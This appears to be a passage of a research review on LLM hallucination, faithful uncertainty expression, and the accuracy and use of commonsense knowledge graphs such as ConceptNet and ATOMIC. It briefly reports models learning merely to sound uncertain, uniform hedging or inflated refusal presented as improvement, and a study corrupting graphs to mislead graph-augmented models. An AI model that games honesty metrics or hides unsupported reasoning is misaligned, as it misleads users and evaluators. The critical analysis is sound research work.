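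Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging predicted errors, but only weakly (AUROC 0.56). Hedges appeared in 27% of wrong answers to questions with a missing detail and 22% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The error rates are not typical, because half the questions had a detail missing and Sadi and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning.

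Training can improve hedging a good deal. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, had each model answer several thousand questions ten times each. They measured how far the answers agreed and added a matching hedge to each one, such as "possible" for a confidence of about 0.5 or "very likely" for 0.8 to 0.9. They then fine-tuned each model on its own hedged answers, without needing anyone to mark them as right or wrong.

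The faithfulness score is averaged over all levels of confidence, so a model can't do well just by sounding sure on easy questions. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the wording has nothing to do with the model's confidence. A model with 13 billion parameters went from 0.52 to 0.78, but it scored only 0.58 when simply told to express uncertainty. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points on three sets of questions.

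The trained model's answers can sound odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original model named Bruce Beresford without hedging, while the trained model said it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. That answer is faithful if the model would usually give another name, but a person would more naturally say they didn't know.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, went further by rewarding the model during training. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence and earns more when the score matches its agreement with itself. It also has to predict what share of its scores will match. If the prediction is F_pred and the true share is F_gold, the training method computes

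Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

and multiplies part of the learning signal for the more faithful answers by 1 + Z. An answer therefore counts for more if the model also judged its own performance correctly. Another model then turns the scores into ordinary hedges, which human raters greatly preferred to those produced by the method of Eikema and colleagues.

The table shows average results on ten sets of questions. It uses a revised version of the earlier scale, so the numbers are not directly comparable with 0.78. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had special instructions to help them hedge.

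| Model | Faithfulness | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, method of Eikema and colleagues | 0.66 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, method of Liu and colleagues | 0.84 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |

A small model can describe its own uncertainty better than much larger ones. The small model is still wrong more often than right, and most people would probably prefer Gemini's answers. The result matters because the same training might work on large models, though Liu and colleagues did not try it on them.

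Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn only to sound uncertain, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Fixed training examples can also become wrong as the model changes, and may then teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer correctly.

### Would the new definition hide errors?

A developer could reduce its model's hallucination rate by adding "I think" to every answer, without correcting any of them. Yona and colleagues argue that this uniform hedging is not faithful, because it doesn't reflect the model's confidence in each answer. They also want developers to keep adding knowledge to their models and to publish how many correct answers a model gives at every error rate. Otherwise, a developer could present a higher refusal rate as an improvement in the model.

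Other researchers support the narrower definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers and found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

Their own experiment shows how much the definition matters. They repeated questions that two small models had answered wrongly, varying the wording and settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion". If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation". At first, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. After they added an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressions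 of uncertainty rose to 32%.

On the narrower definition, one line of instructions removed most of the confabulations, though the models still couldn't answer those questions. The labels are also generous, because one expression of doubt in any version took a question out of the confabulation group, so a user who asked once might still have got a confident error. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the three groups separately. That meets the objection if developers also publish the share of all questions answered wrongly, with or without a hedge.

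Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers, and that constant hedging makes a model look incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't apply to creative writing, and that a model can flag only one date or one line of code. Misplaced hedges may still lead people to reject right answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 49% of right answers that the system had hedged by mistake and 87% of those it hadn't hedged, although the overall differences were not statistically significant.

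### Errors of which the model is sure

Faithful hedging can't help when a model is confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge will fix them. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence than agreement with a well-sourced outside record, because a model can repeat a misconception consistently.

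Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied how such errors arise. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training text. In their example, the same association produces a right answer when the sentence is about where he studied. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and guesses.

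They tested this on about 12,300 facts from Wikidata. When a model got one wrong, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, they classed the error as based on an association. Otherwise, they classed it as a guess. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 errors based on associations and 7,381 guesses. Associations accounted for a larger share of the errors on well-known subjects, about 30%.

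Cheang and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and predict whether its answer is right. The best probe separated guesses from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC was only 0.69 for errors based on associations. For these errors, the probability the model gave its answer was no better than chance, at 0.49. After being trained to refuse, the model refused 82% of the questions on which it would have guessed, but only 33% of those on which an association had misled it.

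These results support the suspicion that a model's internal signals track recall more than truth. They also show that an outside record is most useful when the model is confidently wrong, as when Wikidata corrects its answer for Obama's birthplace. A commonsense graph would help with a false everyday belief only if its contributors didn't share it.

Some researchers expect better probes to detect from a model's internal state whether its answer is true, which would let the model abstain while withholding far fewer right answers. Yona and colleagues doubt that a model represents the truth of every obscure fact. The probes in this experiment did best on obscure subjects. That seems to support the first view, but the probes may have learned mainly that the model hardly knew the subject, since the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page separated guesses from right answers almost as well,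 with an AUROC of 0.87. When the test mixed both kinds of error, the probes' AUROC fell to about 0.8, within the range that Yona and colleagues found elsewhere.

Even an imperfect measure of a model's confidence can be useful. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six small models to decline questions using only the probabilities they gave their own words. The method did about as well as training on answers that people had marked as right or wrong.

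### Deciding when to search and what to believe

Yona and colleagues argue that access to a graph or a search engine makes it more important for a model to estimate its own uncertainty. The model has to decide when to search, since looking up everything is wasteful and looking up too little is dangerous. It also has to choose between its own answer and a source that contradicts it. If a web page gives a different birthday for Chopin's father than the model does, the model should be more willing to use the page's date when its own answer is little better than a guess. Most tests score only the final answer, so a good search engine can hide a model's poor judgement until a search fails.

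A system does need some signal to decide when to search, but that signal doesn't have to come from the model. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the decision on counts from the training text. The system searches before answering if the people and things in the question appear, on average, fewer than 1,000 times in that text. It then checks each sentence the model writes. If a sentence links two names that never occur near each other in the training text, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence.

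The method beat its best rival by 5 to 12 percentage points on questions that required several facts, in tests using open models whose training text is public. One rival, which searched when the model's internal signals suggested doubt, answered 17.5% of one question set correctly with the smallest model, compared with 29.7% for a single search before every answer and 22.6% for no search. In one case, this rival found little uncertainty when the model named the wrong film director, although counts from the training text showed that the film and the director never appeared together.

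Min and colleagues acknowledge that two names can appear together even when a claim linking them is false. Their check would presumably accept the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, since the two names often appear together. It also doesn't determine which source to believe, so it leaves the second half of Yona and colleagues' argument unanswered.

### Checking what the model has read

An alternative approach to honesty is to check the training text directly for the answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, built such a system for Pythia, an older open model. One component finds the ten passages in the training text most similar to the question, and another judges whether any of them contains enough information to answer it. If one does, the model answers using that passage. Otherwise, the system replies "I don't know".

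The researchers combined two measures into one score: the share of attempted answers that were right, and the share of answerable questions that the system got right. Their system scored 58.6 out of 100, and the best alternative scored 40.1. The comparison favors the new system, because it could read a relevant passage while the alternatives relied on the model's memory. The untrained model scored 40.0 when given the passages without the component that judges them. Adding that component raised the score to 46.6, and training the model to use the passages raised it to 58.6.

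Kusuma and colleagues also found that Pythia's answer probabilities were almost the same whether or not its training text contained the answer. This weakens the case for hedging based on those probabilities, though Pythia is much weaker than current models. They show that inconsistent answers are a poor sign of missing knowledge. An earlier method treated a question as unanswerable if the model sometimes got it wrong, but the training text contained the answer to 94.7% of such questions.

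Most developers keep their training text private, which limits this approach. Min and colleagues used another model's public training text instead, and still improved the answers of GPT-5's chat version. Common sense is a harder problem, because a search of the training text might find no passage saying that gunshot victims rarely grin. A system that answered only when it found such a passage would reply "I don't know" to a question that almost any adult, and probably the model itself, could answer.

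## How accurate and complete commonsense graphs are

People build commonsense graphs to write down rules that a search of ordinary text may not turn up, such as the rule that gunshot victims rarely grin. For the best-known graphs, people mostly checked samples, and they judged whether an entry was plausible without comparing it with evidence. Supporters still often describe curated knowledge as verified, which suggests that someone has checked every entry. The 2025 call for a public resource, for example, proposes a store of "trusted and verified knowledge".

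Some descriptions of these graphs are generous about how much of the content experts curated. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) describes ConceptNet as a mixture of crowdsourcing, games and expert-made resources, but recommends open graphs "curated by experts" as a more reliable source than GPT-3. Its own procedure first cleans ConceptNet's output by removing duplicates and any concept longer than three words. The paper adds that users could also remove concepts from less reliable sources.

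### How people made and checked the entries

ConceptNet is only as reliable as the sources it combines. Besides the statements from volunteers and games, Speer and colleagues included WordNet, a dictionary database made by experts, and OpenCyc, a free part of Cyc. Most of the graph consists of links that a program extracted from Wiktionary. If anyone checked those links, it was the dictionary's editors, who were concerned with words rather than everyday rules.

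Each link in ConceptNet also has a weight, a number meant to show how strongly it expresses a claim. In a pilot test for *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) found that entries with a weight of 0.5 or less were unreliable.

For ATOMIC, Sap and colleagues asked up to three paid workers about each event and relation, and each worker could give up to four answers. After removing workers who seemed unreliable, they had others judge the answers for a random subset of events. The judges considered 86.2% of the answers valid, ranging from 78% for descriptions of PersonX's character to 95% for PersonX's feelings after the event.

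Hwang and colleagues built ATOMIC 2020, which has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations, mostly from ATOMIC and ConceptNet. They kept ATOMIC's 877,000 triples, paid workers to write more, and added two large new relations, one for the uses of objects and one for things that can prevent an event. They also took 172,000 triples from ConceptNet, after removing low-weight entries, dictionary knowledge and geographical facts.

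Workers checked a random tenth of the triples from each ConceptNet relation that Hwang and colleagues chose. Relations included without further editing had an acceptance rate of at least 93%. For three relations, covering abilities, properties and motives, workers also checked every entry, partly to remove prejudiced descriptions of people.

### How raters judged the graphs

Hwang and colleagues then compared four graphs by drawing 3,000 random triples from each. Each triple was rated by three of 173 recruited workers who had passed a qualification test. The researchers accepted a triple if most of its raters considered it always, often, sometimes or likely true, and rejected it if most considered it far-fetched, false or meaningless. Raters could also decline to judge.

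| Graph | Origin | Accepted | Rejected | No judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | Paid workers, plus selected ConceptNet entries | 91.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| ConceptNet, commonsense part | Volunteers, games and existing databases | 88.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| ATOMIC | Paid workers | 88.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| TransOMCS | Automatic extraction from web text | 41.7% | 53.4% | 4.9% |

Entries that people wrote or selected were about twice as likely to pass as entries that a program extracted from web sentences. This supports the argument for paying people to record common sense, at least over using the extraction methods of 2020. West and colleagues later found that a language model with a good filter could do better than either.

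The results for ConceptNet cover only a commonsense subset of about 300,000 triples, so they don't show how accurate the whole graph is. Accuracy also varied by relation. Raters accepted 96% of ConceptNet's entries about what things are for, but only 72% of those about what is part of what.

"Accepted" is also a weak standard. For triples about people's behaviour, most accepted ratings in the three hand-made graphs were "sometimes or likely true", not "always or often true". The wording of the task also seems to affect acceptance rates. Sap and colleagues' workers accepted 78% of ATOMIC's descriptions of character, while Hwang and colleagues' workers accepted 91%. Raters in the 2020 study agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

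Some rejected triples were not mistakes. Hwang and colleagues had deliberately collected unusual uses of objects, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. When raters judged whether these uses were likely, they often called them far-fetched.

Even a small error rate leaves many bad entries in a large graph. If the sample is representative, raters would reject about 88,000 of ATOMIC's triples and about 87,000 of ATOMIC 2020's. The chance of an error also grows when an answer relies on several triples. If a system drew five triples from ATOMIC at random, raters would accept all five about 54% of the time (0.885⁵). Real systems choose triples by relevance, so this is only a rough guide.

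### How much everyday knowledge the graphs cover

ConceptNet has about 3.4 million English triples, but Hwang and colleagues found that 90% of them are taxonomic or lexical. Taxonomic triples put things into classes, such as mangoes into fruit, and lexical triples link words, such as synonyms. That leaves roughly 340,000 triples for everything else, including what objects are for, where people keep them and what causes what. A program that looks up "grin" is therefore much more likely to find a related word than a reason people grin.

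No complete list of everyday truths exists, so Hwang and colleagues compared the graphs with one another. They simplified the wording of each triple, for example by removing "PersonX" and reducing verbs to their basic form, and looked for the same triple in the other graph. Only 0.3% of the triples in ConceptNet's commonsense part were also in ATOMIC, and 0.1% of ATOMIC's were in ConceptNet. ATOMIC 2020 contained 46% of ConceptNet's commonsense triples, but this overlap isn't independent confirmation, because its makers had copied many of them from ConceptNet.

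The overlap between ATOMIC and ConceptNet is tiny partly because ATOMIC covers social behaviour, while ConceptNet mostly covers words and objects. The test also misses paraphrases. It can match "PersonX eats breakfast" with "eat breakfast" but presumably not with "have a morning meal". Still, the results suggest that a system using only one of these graphs will lack a great deal that the other contains.

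Paraphrases also cause problems inside a graph. ATOMIC has about 310,000 different phrases, and 85% of them appear only once. A phrase that appears once has a single link, so a program can't continue from it to a further cause or effect. Two workers who worded the same idea differently may have created two such phrases.

Hwang and colleagues, who built ATOMIC 2020, one of the main commonsense graphs, argue that hand-made graphs will never cover every situation a system might encounter. They propose using such graphs both to look up facts and to train language models that can complete triples about new events and objects. In their test, raters accepted 84.5% of the completions from a small model trained on ATOMIC 2020 and 73% of those from GPT-3, which was given only a few examples.

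### Kinds of fault

Some entries are false or meaningless. In Hwang and colleagues' study, for example, one triple states that a dandelion is used for love, and another that a Democrat desires "matter". Raters declined to judge these triples rather than rejecting them. Such entries came mostly from TransOMCS, whose extraction program may have parsed the source sentences incorrectly. A person can spot them immediately, but a program that checks only whether a triple is in the graph will accept them.

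Entries that are true only in some circumstances are harder to notice. ATOMIC lists dialing 911 as something a person needs to do to call the police, which is true in the United States but not in Britain, where the number is 999. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, being unable to read would hinder a person from writing stories. This is a sensible guess unless we know that the person has already written some. They wanted entries like this because they thought language models might already handle statements that are always true.

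A plain triple has no field for a country, a date or an exception. Supporters of curated knowledge concede this, as Chaudhri and colleagues do with their example of the drug and the gene. More careful checking can remove the entry about 911, but limiting it to the countries where it is true requires a richer format.

The graphs also contain few statements about what does not happen. Hwang and colleagues left ConceptNet's negative relations for abilities and properties out of ATOMIC 2020 because they thought these mostly expressed loose links between words. ATOMIC 2020 does record what people don't want, such as bakers not wanting bad yeast, but in only 2,838 triples, about 0.2% of the graph. Its 107,000 entries about what can prevent an event partly make up for this.

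In the case of the grinning woman, a program can't infer that gunshot victims rarely grin just because the graph has no triple linking gunshots to grins. The triple may be missing because the link is false or because nobody thought to enter it.

Words with several meanings cause a different kind of error. ConceptNet contains the triple (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license), which is right for driving a car but not for driving a nail or a golf ball. The 2016 version could separate the noun "drive" from the verb, but it didn't distinguish between the verb's meanings. A correct entry can therefore become a false premise when a program matches it to the wrong meaning.

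Finally, contributors may record a prejudice as common knowledge. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, found that ConceptNet linked "lawyer" to "dishonest" and listed brainwashing as a use of churches. To measure how common such entries were, they collected over 100,000 ConceptNet triples about 329 groups, including professions, religions and nationalities. They turned each triple into a sentence, hid the group's name, and had two programs classify the sentence as positive, negative or neutral.

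One program marked 3.4% of the triples as positive or negative, and the other marked 4.5%. The results varied widely between groups, and for some groups as many as 17% of the triples were negative. The overall rate was much higher in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites, where the two programs marked 37% and 39% of the sentences.

These figures are rough estimates because the programs often disagreed with people. When the program that found 3.4% marked a ConceptNet entry as prejudiced, people agreed only about a third of the time, and it missed 30% of the entries that people considered prejudiced. The totals also include flattering generalisations, which are unfair in a different way from insults. Still, the figures show that ConceptNet contains more than a handful of stereotypes, and a system that cites one as common sense gives it undeserved authority.

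### Upkeep

Entries can also go out of date. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) includes in its survey a ConceptNet statement that people start surfing the web by switching on their computer. That made sense when most people went online at a desk, but many now use a phone that is already on. The statement has no date, so a program cannot tell that it describes an earlier period.

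Someone therefore has to keep revising a commonsense graph, even though everyday rules seem more permanent than news. Hwang and colleagues built ATOMIC 2020 from ConceptNet 5.7, the latest release at the time. Later corrections to ConceptNet don't reach the triples they copied unless someone updates ATOMIC 2020 too. A program that consults a graph over the internet avoids this problem, but it stops working if nobody maintains the server.

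Hwang and colleagues wanted to include Cyc, the most carefully hand-checked of these collections, in their comparison, but its owner had discontinued the research licence and a commercial one cost over $1 million. Their study therefore has no independent accuracy figure for Cyc.

### Whether common sense has a fact of the matter

A rater can reject a triple because it is false or because the rater and the triple's author have different ideas of common sense. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) measured how much people agree by having 2,046 people rate 4,407 statements. These included 581 from ConceptNet, 697 from ATOMIC, and others from news articles, political emails and books of sayings. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

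A statement's consensus score depends on p, the share of people who agree with it:

c = 2 · |p − ½|

The score is 1 if everyone agrees or everyone disagrees, and 0 if opinion is evenly split. The awareness score, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The two combine into a measure that Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality:

m = √(c · a)

For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that "experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of them thought most others would agree. That gives a consensus score of c = 0.73, with a = 0.95 and m = 0.83. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed that 80% of success is showing up, so that statement's consensus score is 0.14.

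People agreed most on plainly worded, factual statements about the everyday physical world. According to CSSLab, Whiting and Watts' research group at the University of Pennsylvania, race and political views made little difference to how far people's answers matched common sense. CSSLab's *How "Common" is Common Sense?* reports that people predicted others' views on technical matters almost perfectly on average, but overestimated how many would agree with statements about religion.

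Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who shared the same views on a whole set of statements, and found that such collective common sense is rare. According to Ruomeng Liu's 2024 seminar slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, only about 8% of people shared the same views on a quarter of a sample of 50 statements, and almost nobody did on half. Each person had rated few of these statements, so a statistical model filled in the missing answers. Liu notes that this probably made agreement look higher than it was.

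However, the measure is very strict. Suppose 90% of people give the usual answer to each of 13 statements, independently of their other answers. Only 0.9¹³, or about 25%, would give the usual answer to all 13. In the study, people also had to match on what they thought others believed. The figure can therefore be low even if people broadly agree on most individual rules, which is the agreement that matters to someone checking a single premise.

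Nguyen and colleagues gave the same statements to 35 language models, from small early ones to GPT-5. They scored each model on how often its answers matched the human majority's view and how often it correctly predicted that view. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Many of these models are now old, and a model's popularity with users did not predict its score.

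The statements included slogans and sayings on which reasonable people differ, so a model can score low without being wrong. Almost all the models did noticeably better on facts and on statements about the physical world. The human majority is also sometimes wrong, so a model that corrected a common misconception would lose points.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how consistent the human results were by repeatedly splitting the people into two random halves and comparing the statements' commonsensicality scores between the halves. The correlation was 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. They interpret this as a sign that people's ideas of common sense vary, but part of the mismatch must be chance, because each half had only about 12 ratings per statement. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores.

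### Whether tests of common sense measure it

Researchers also disagree about what counts as common sense. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, distinguish it from "referenced" knowledge, which people have proved or written down in sources such as textbooks and laws. By this definition, it is common sense that mountains are high, while the height of Mount Fuji is referenced knowledge. In their study, the most useful signs of common sense were that people can learn it from their own experience and that it rests on shared belief rather than proof.

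Three researchers used these criteria to label 100 questions from each of two standard tests. They judged that 27% (±9 percentage points) of the questions in CommonsenseQA and 56% (±10) of those in CommonsenseQA 2.0 did not concern common sense. One item in the second test is the statement that electrons are smaller than mesons, a type of subatomic particle. This is not common sense, and the test's answer of "no" is wrong because every meson is heavier than an electron.

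Do and colleagues also labelled 300 questions from each test and compared the accuracy of four language models on commonsense and referenced knowledge. Three of the models did four to seven points worse on common sense, while ChatGPT showed little difference. This evidence is weak. If the earlier share held, only about 80 of the 300 CommonsenseQA questions concerned referenced knowledge, so a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

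A high score on CommonsenseQA 2.0 may mostly reflect knowledge of recorded facts, and a graph that raises the score may have supplied such facts. Nguyen and colleagues also mention audits of commonsense tests in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers.

### What it would take to call an entry verified

Whether a physical rule is true doesn't depend on opinion. Anyone can test whether ice melts in a warm room, and hospital records could in principle show how often people with gunshot wounds smile. The accuracy of a social rule, such as one about what a person will want after a compliment, varies with the people and place. A survey can show what most people expect, which is often the right standard for natural language inference.

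For rules like these, "verified" should mean that a specific share of a specific group accepted the entry at a specific time. A graph could store those details with each triple, much as Wikidata stores references. If an entry is labeled only "true", readers can't tell whether 60% or 99% of raters agreed. The same applies to a graph written by a language model, whose entries may pass a filter without anyone looking at them.

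Checking every entry this way would be expensive but possible. If three people each spent 30 seconds on every triple in ATOMIC 2020, the work would take about 33,000 hours and cost about $500,000 at the $15 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid their raters. The ratings would still reflect only what those raters found plausible, and raters from another country might have marked the entry about dialling 911 differently.

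### Repairing errors and covering a limited domain

Supporters of curated graphs can reply that people found all these faults because they could read the entries, and that people can also fix them. ATOMIC 2020 gives some evidence for this. Raters accepted 84% of ConceptNet's triples about abilities and 86% of those about properties. After workers checked such entries one by one for ATOMIC 2020, raters accepted 94% for each relation. The workers who removed bad entries and those who rated the result may have shared blind spots, but there were clearly fewer obvious errors.

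Repairs don't always work so well. Hwang and colleagues combined several of ConceptNet's relations about parts and materials into one, and raters accepted only 75% of the resulting triples. Mehrabi and colleagues removed the ConceptNet entries that their programs marked as biased and retrained a model on the rest. The model produced fewer biased triples, but human raters judged its output lower in quality overall. One possible reason is that the filter also deleted many harmless entries, since the programs were often wrong. Having people review the marked entries before deletion would probably keep more of the harmless ones.

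Incompleteness is also less of a problem in a limited domain. Suppose a company wants a graph for a kitchen robot that handles 200 kinds of object. With ten relations per object and five entries per relation, the graph would have 10,000 triples, and three people could check them all in about 250 hours of work. Most entries would concern the physical world, where people agree most, and the company could mark exceptions for its own equipment. The graph wouldn't cover what the robot's owner means by a sarcastic remark, so the system would need another source of common sense for questions outside the domain.

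## Whether a graph makes the answers more correct

Even a complete and accurate graph helps only if a system finds the right entries and the model uses them well. Researchers measure the benefit by running the same model with and without the graph. The gains are clearest when a test's questions or answers come from the graph itself. A large comparison from 2026 shows almost no gain on questions that combine facts about people and places with common sense.

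### How early systems used ConceptNet

Around 2020, many systems combined a language model with a graph neural network, a program that passes numbers along the links of a graph so that each node's numbers come to reflect its neighbours. Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, describe a system of this kind that answers multiple-choice questions with the help of ConceptNet. It handles each answer option in five steps:

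1. A program finds the concepts mentioned in the question and the option, and collects the nodes on paths of up to two links between them.
2. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reads the question, the option and the name of each node, and gives the node a relevance score. The system keeps the 200 highest-scoring nodes.
3. The system adds a node that stands for the question and option as a whole, and links it to the concepts they mention.
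4. The graph neural network updates every node five times.
5. A small network computes a score for the option from RoBERTa's reading of the text, the final state of the question node and a summary of the other nodes.

The option with the highest score is the answer. In the fourth step, each node t changes according to

new h_t = f(Σ α_st · m_st) + old h_t

where h_t is the list of numbers that describes the node, and the sum covers its neighbours s and the node itself. The message m_st depends on the relation between the two nodes. The weight α_st determines how much the message counts, and depends partly on the relevance scores.

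RoBERTa answered 68.7% of CommonsenseQA's questions correctly by itself and 73.4% with this system. An earlier graph system reached 71.1%, but four others scored within half a point of RoBERTa alone. The gain from ConceptNet therefore depended on how a system used it.

The graph also helped with negation. When asked what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair, RoBERTa chose "hair brush" and the combined system chose "art supply". Accuracy on questions containing words such as "not" rose from 54.2% to 58.8%, though the system still failed on a double negative.

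Using a larger model could improve accuracy more than adding the graph. On CommonsenseQA's official test, the combined system scored 76.1%, while UnifiedQA, a language model about 30 times as large, scored 79.1%. GPT-4o-mini later reached 91% without a graph.

### Whether the systems used the facts they displayed

The weights in a graph neural network don't prove which links its answer depended on, even when they look like sensible reasoning. For example, when Yasunaga and colleagues' system was given a question about crabs whose answer was "salt water", the largest weights ran through "sea" and "ocean".

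*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested similar systems by corrupting their graphs. One method trained a program by trial and error to alter a graph without lowering the model's accuracy, and the other used simple rules to choose the changes. Both methods produced graphs that differed greatly from the original in meaning and structure, yet the models performed about as well with them.

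If a model had relied on the meaning of links, such as the one between crabs and the ocean, replacing them with meaningless ones should have caused more errors. The models probably got their answers from the language model's own knowledge, or from some cruder property of the graph that survived the changes. The study shows that a system can give a right answer and display nonsense as the reason. It doesn't show that all damage to the graph is harmless, because the program looked for changes that would leave accuracy intact.

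*GNN is a Counter?* (2021) examined the graph components of leading systems to see what they computed. A very simple counting component did better than all the existing ones on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Counting could help if right answers tend to have more links to the words in the question than wrong answers do. The system would then be using the graph, but showing one sensible path from it would not accurately describe how the system used it.

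CommonsenseQA also favours ConceptNet, because the benchmark's makers built its questions around linked concepts from that graph. ConceptNet therefore always covers the main concept and the right answer, but it might not for questions from real users. Yasunaga and colleagues used a graph of diseases and drugs for medical exam questions. Accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 38.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

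### Graphs and ordinary text

A gain over a model working from memory doesn't show that the system needs a graph, because a search through ordinary text might help as much. Yasunaga and colleagues' results on OpenBookQA allow an indirect comparison of the two.

| System | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| AristoRoBERTa, given science facts as text | 78.4% | 82.8% |

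The version that read relevant sentences scored almost 14 points higher than plain RoBERTa, while adding the graph to plain RoBERTa raised its score by three points. Some of the 14 points may come from other differences between the two models. The text also had an advantage because its facts came from a collection supplied with the test. The graph still added about four points when the model had the text, so the two sources were not interchangeable. Three other graph systems lowered that model's accuracy by three to seven points.

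In Guan and colleagues' small experiment with KGR, which corrects a model's draft against a graph, the results with the graph and with a web search differed by only about one question in 50. Neither experiment used a current model. A better test would give one current model the same questions with a graph, with a good text search and with both, using questions not based on either source.

### A test with why-questions

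*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) provides a newer and much larger test, with 15,000 questions that ask for an explanation. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. The accepted answers are that An isn't a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003, long after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi didn't become president through a public election. Wikidata has the facts needed for every question, but the model has to supply the everyday rule, for example that people can't vote before they are born.

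Toroghi and colleagues combined a language model, human judgment and a graph to write the questions. They gave GPT-5.1 general rules taken from older tests and had it propose more. One proposed rule was that a person needs no visa to attend an event if the host country lets citizens of that person's country make short visits without one. Two people checked each rule, and the researchers kept only those both considered valid.

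They then turned each rule into a question with blanks for the person, event and countries, and searched Wikidata for entities that fitted. One of these questions was why the German politician Katarina Barley wouldn't need a visa to watch the 2024 Champions League final. Finally, two people read the relevant part of Wikidata and looked for other explanations, such as Barley's British citizenship, and the researchers kept those that both had found. They took the facts from Wikidata because they considered models good at general rules but prone to inventing facts about entities.

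They split the questions into two equal groups by how many triples Wikidata holds about the entities. Both groups use the same rules, so the comparison mainly isolates the effect of how well known an entity is. The table shows the share of answers judged correct.

| System | Little-known entities | Well-known entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with KGR | 56.2% | 62.3% |
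| GPT-5.1 with KB-Binder | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% |

KGR lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by about one point on little-known entities and raised it by about two on well-known ones, for an average gain of half a point across both groups. Switching to o3 without a graph raised accuracy by more than nine points.

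This is surprising, because a graph should help most with entities that the model has read little about. Missing facts can't explain the result, since Wikidata had everything required. One possible reason is that KGR corrects the claims in a draft but doesn't look for a better explanation. Suppose the draft says that An couldn't vote for Choi because An was abroad on election day. KGR might find no support for this in Wikidata, but checking that claim wouldn't lead it to find out how Choi became president.

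KB-Binder did badly for a different reason. It has the model translate the question into a formal query, which it then runs on the graph. This suits a question like "Where was Chopin born?", which corresponds to a single relation. But Wikidata has no relation for "the reason why An couldn't vote for Choi", so even a well-formed query can't return the whole answer.

These results count against two methods, not against graphs in general. Toroghi and colleagues didn't test Toroghi's earlier method, R3, which has the model state the rule it is using and then ties each factual step to a triple. R3 seems better suited to these questions. The models tested are also no longer the best available, and a newer one might use the graph better or need it less.

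The scoring has limits too. Another model, GPT-4o, decided whether each answer was equivalent to one on the list, so it could misjudge an answer or reject a good explanation that nobody had listed. It could also accept an answer that gave a listed reason along with false details. To measure such details, the researchers calculated

factuality = claims supported by Wikidata or Wikipedia ÷ all claims in the answer

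for answers already judged correct. An answer with three supported claims out of four scores 0.75. Scores were modest for all the models they examined and lower for little-known entities, so right answers often contained unsupported claims. KGR is designed to remove false claims, and a measure that looks only for the right reason would miss much of that benefit.

### Tests whose answers come from the graph

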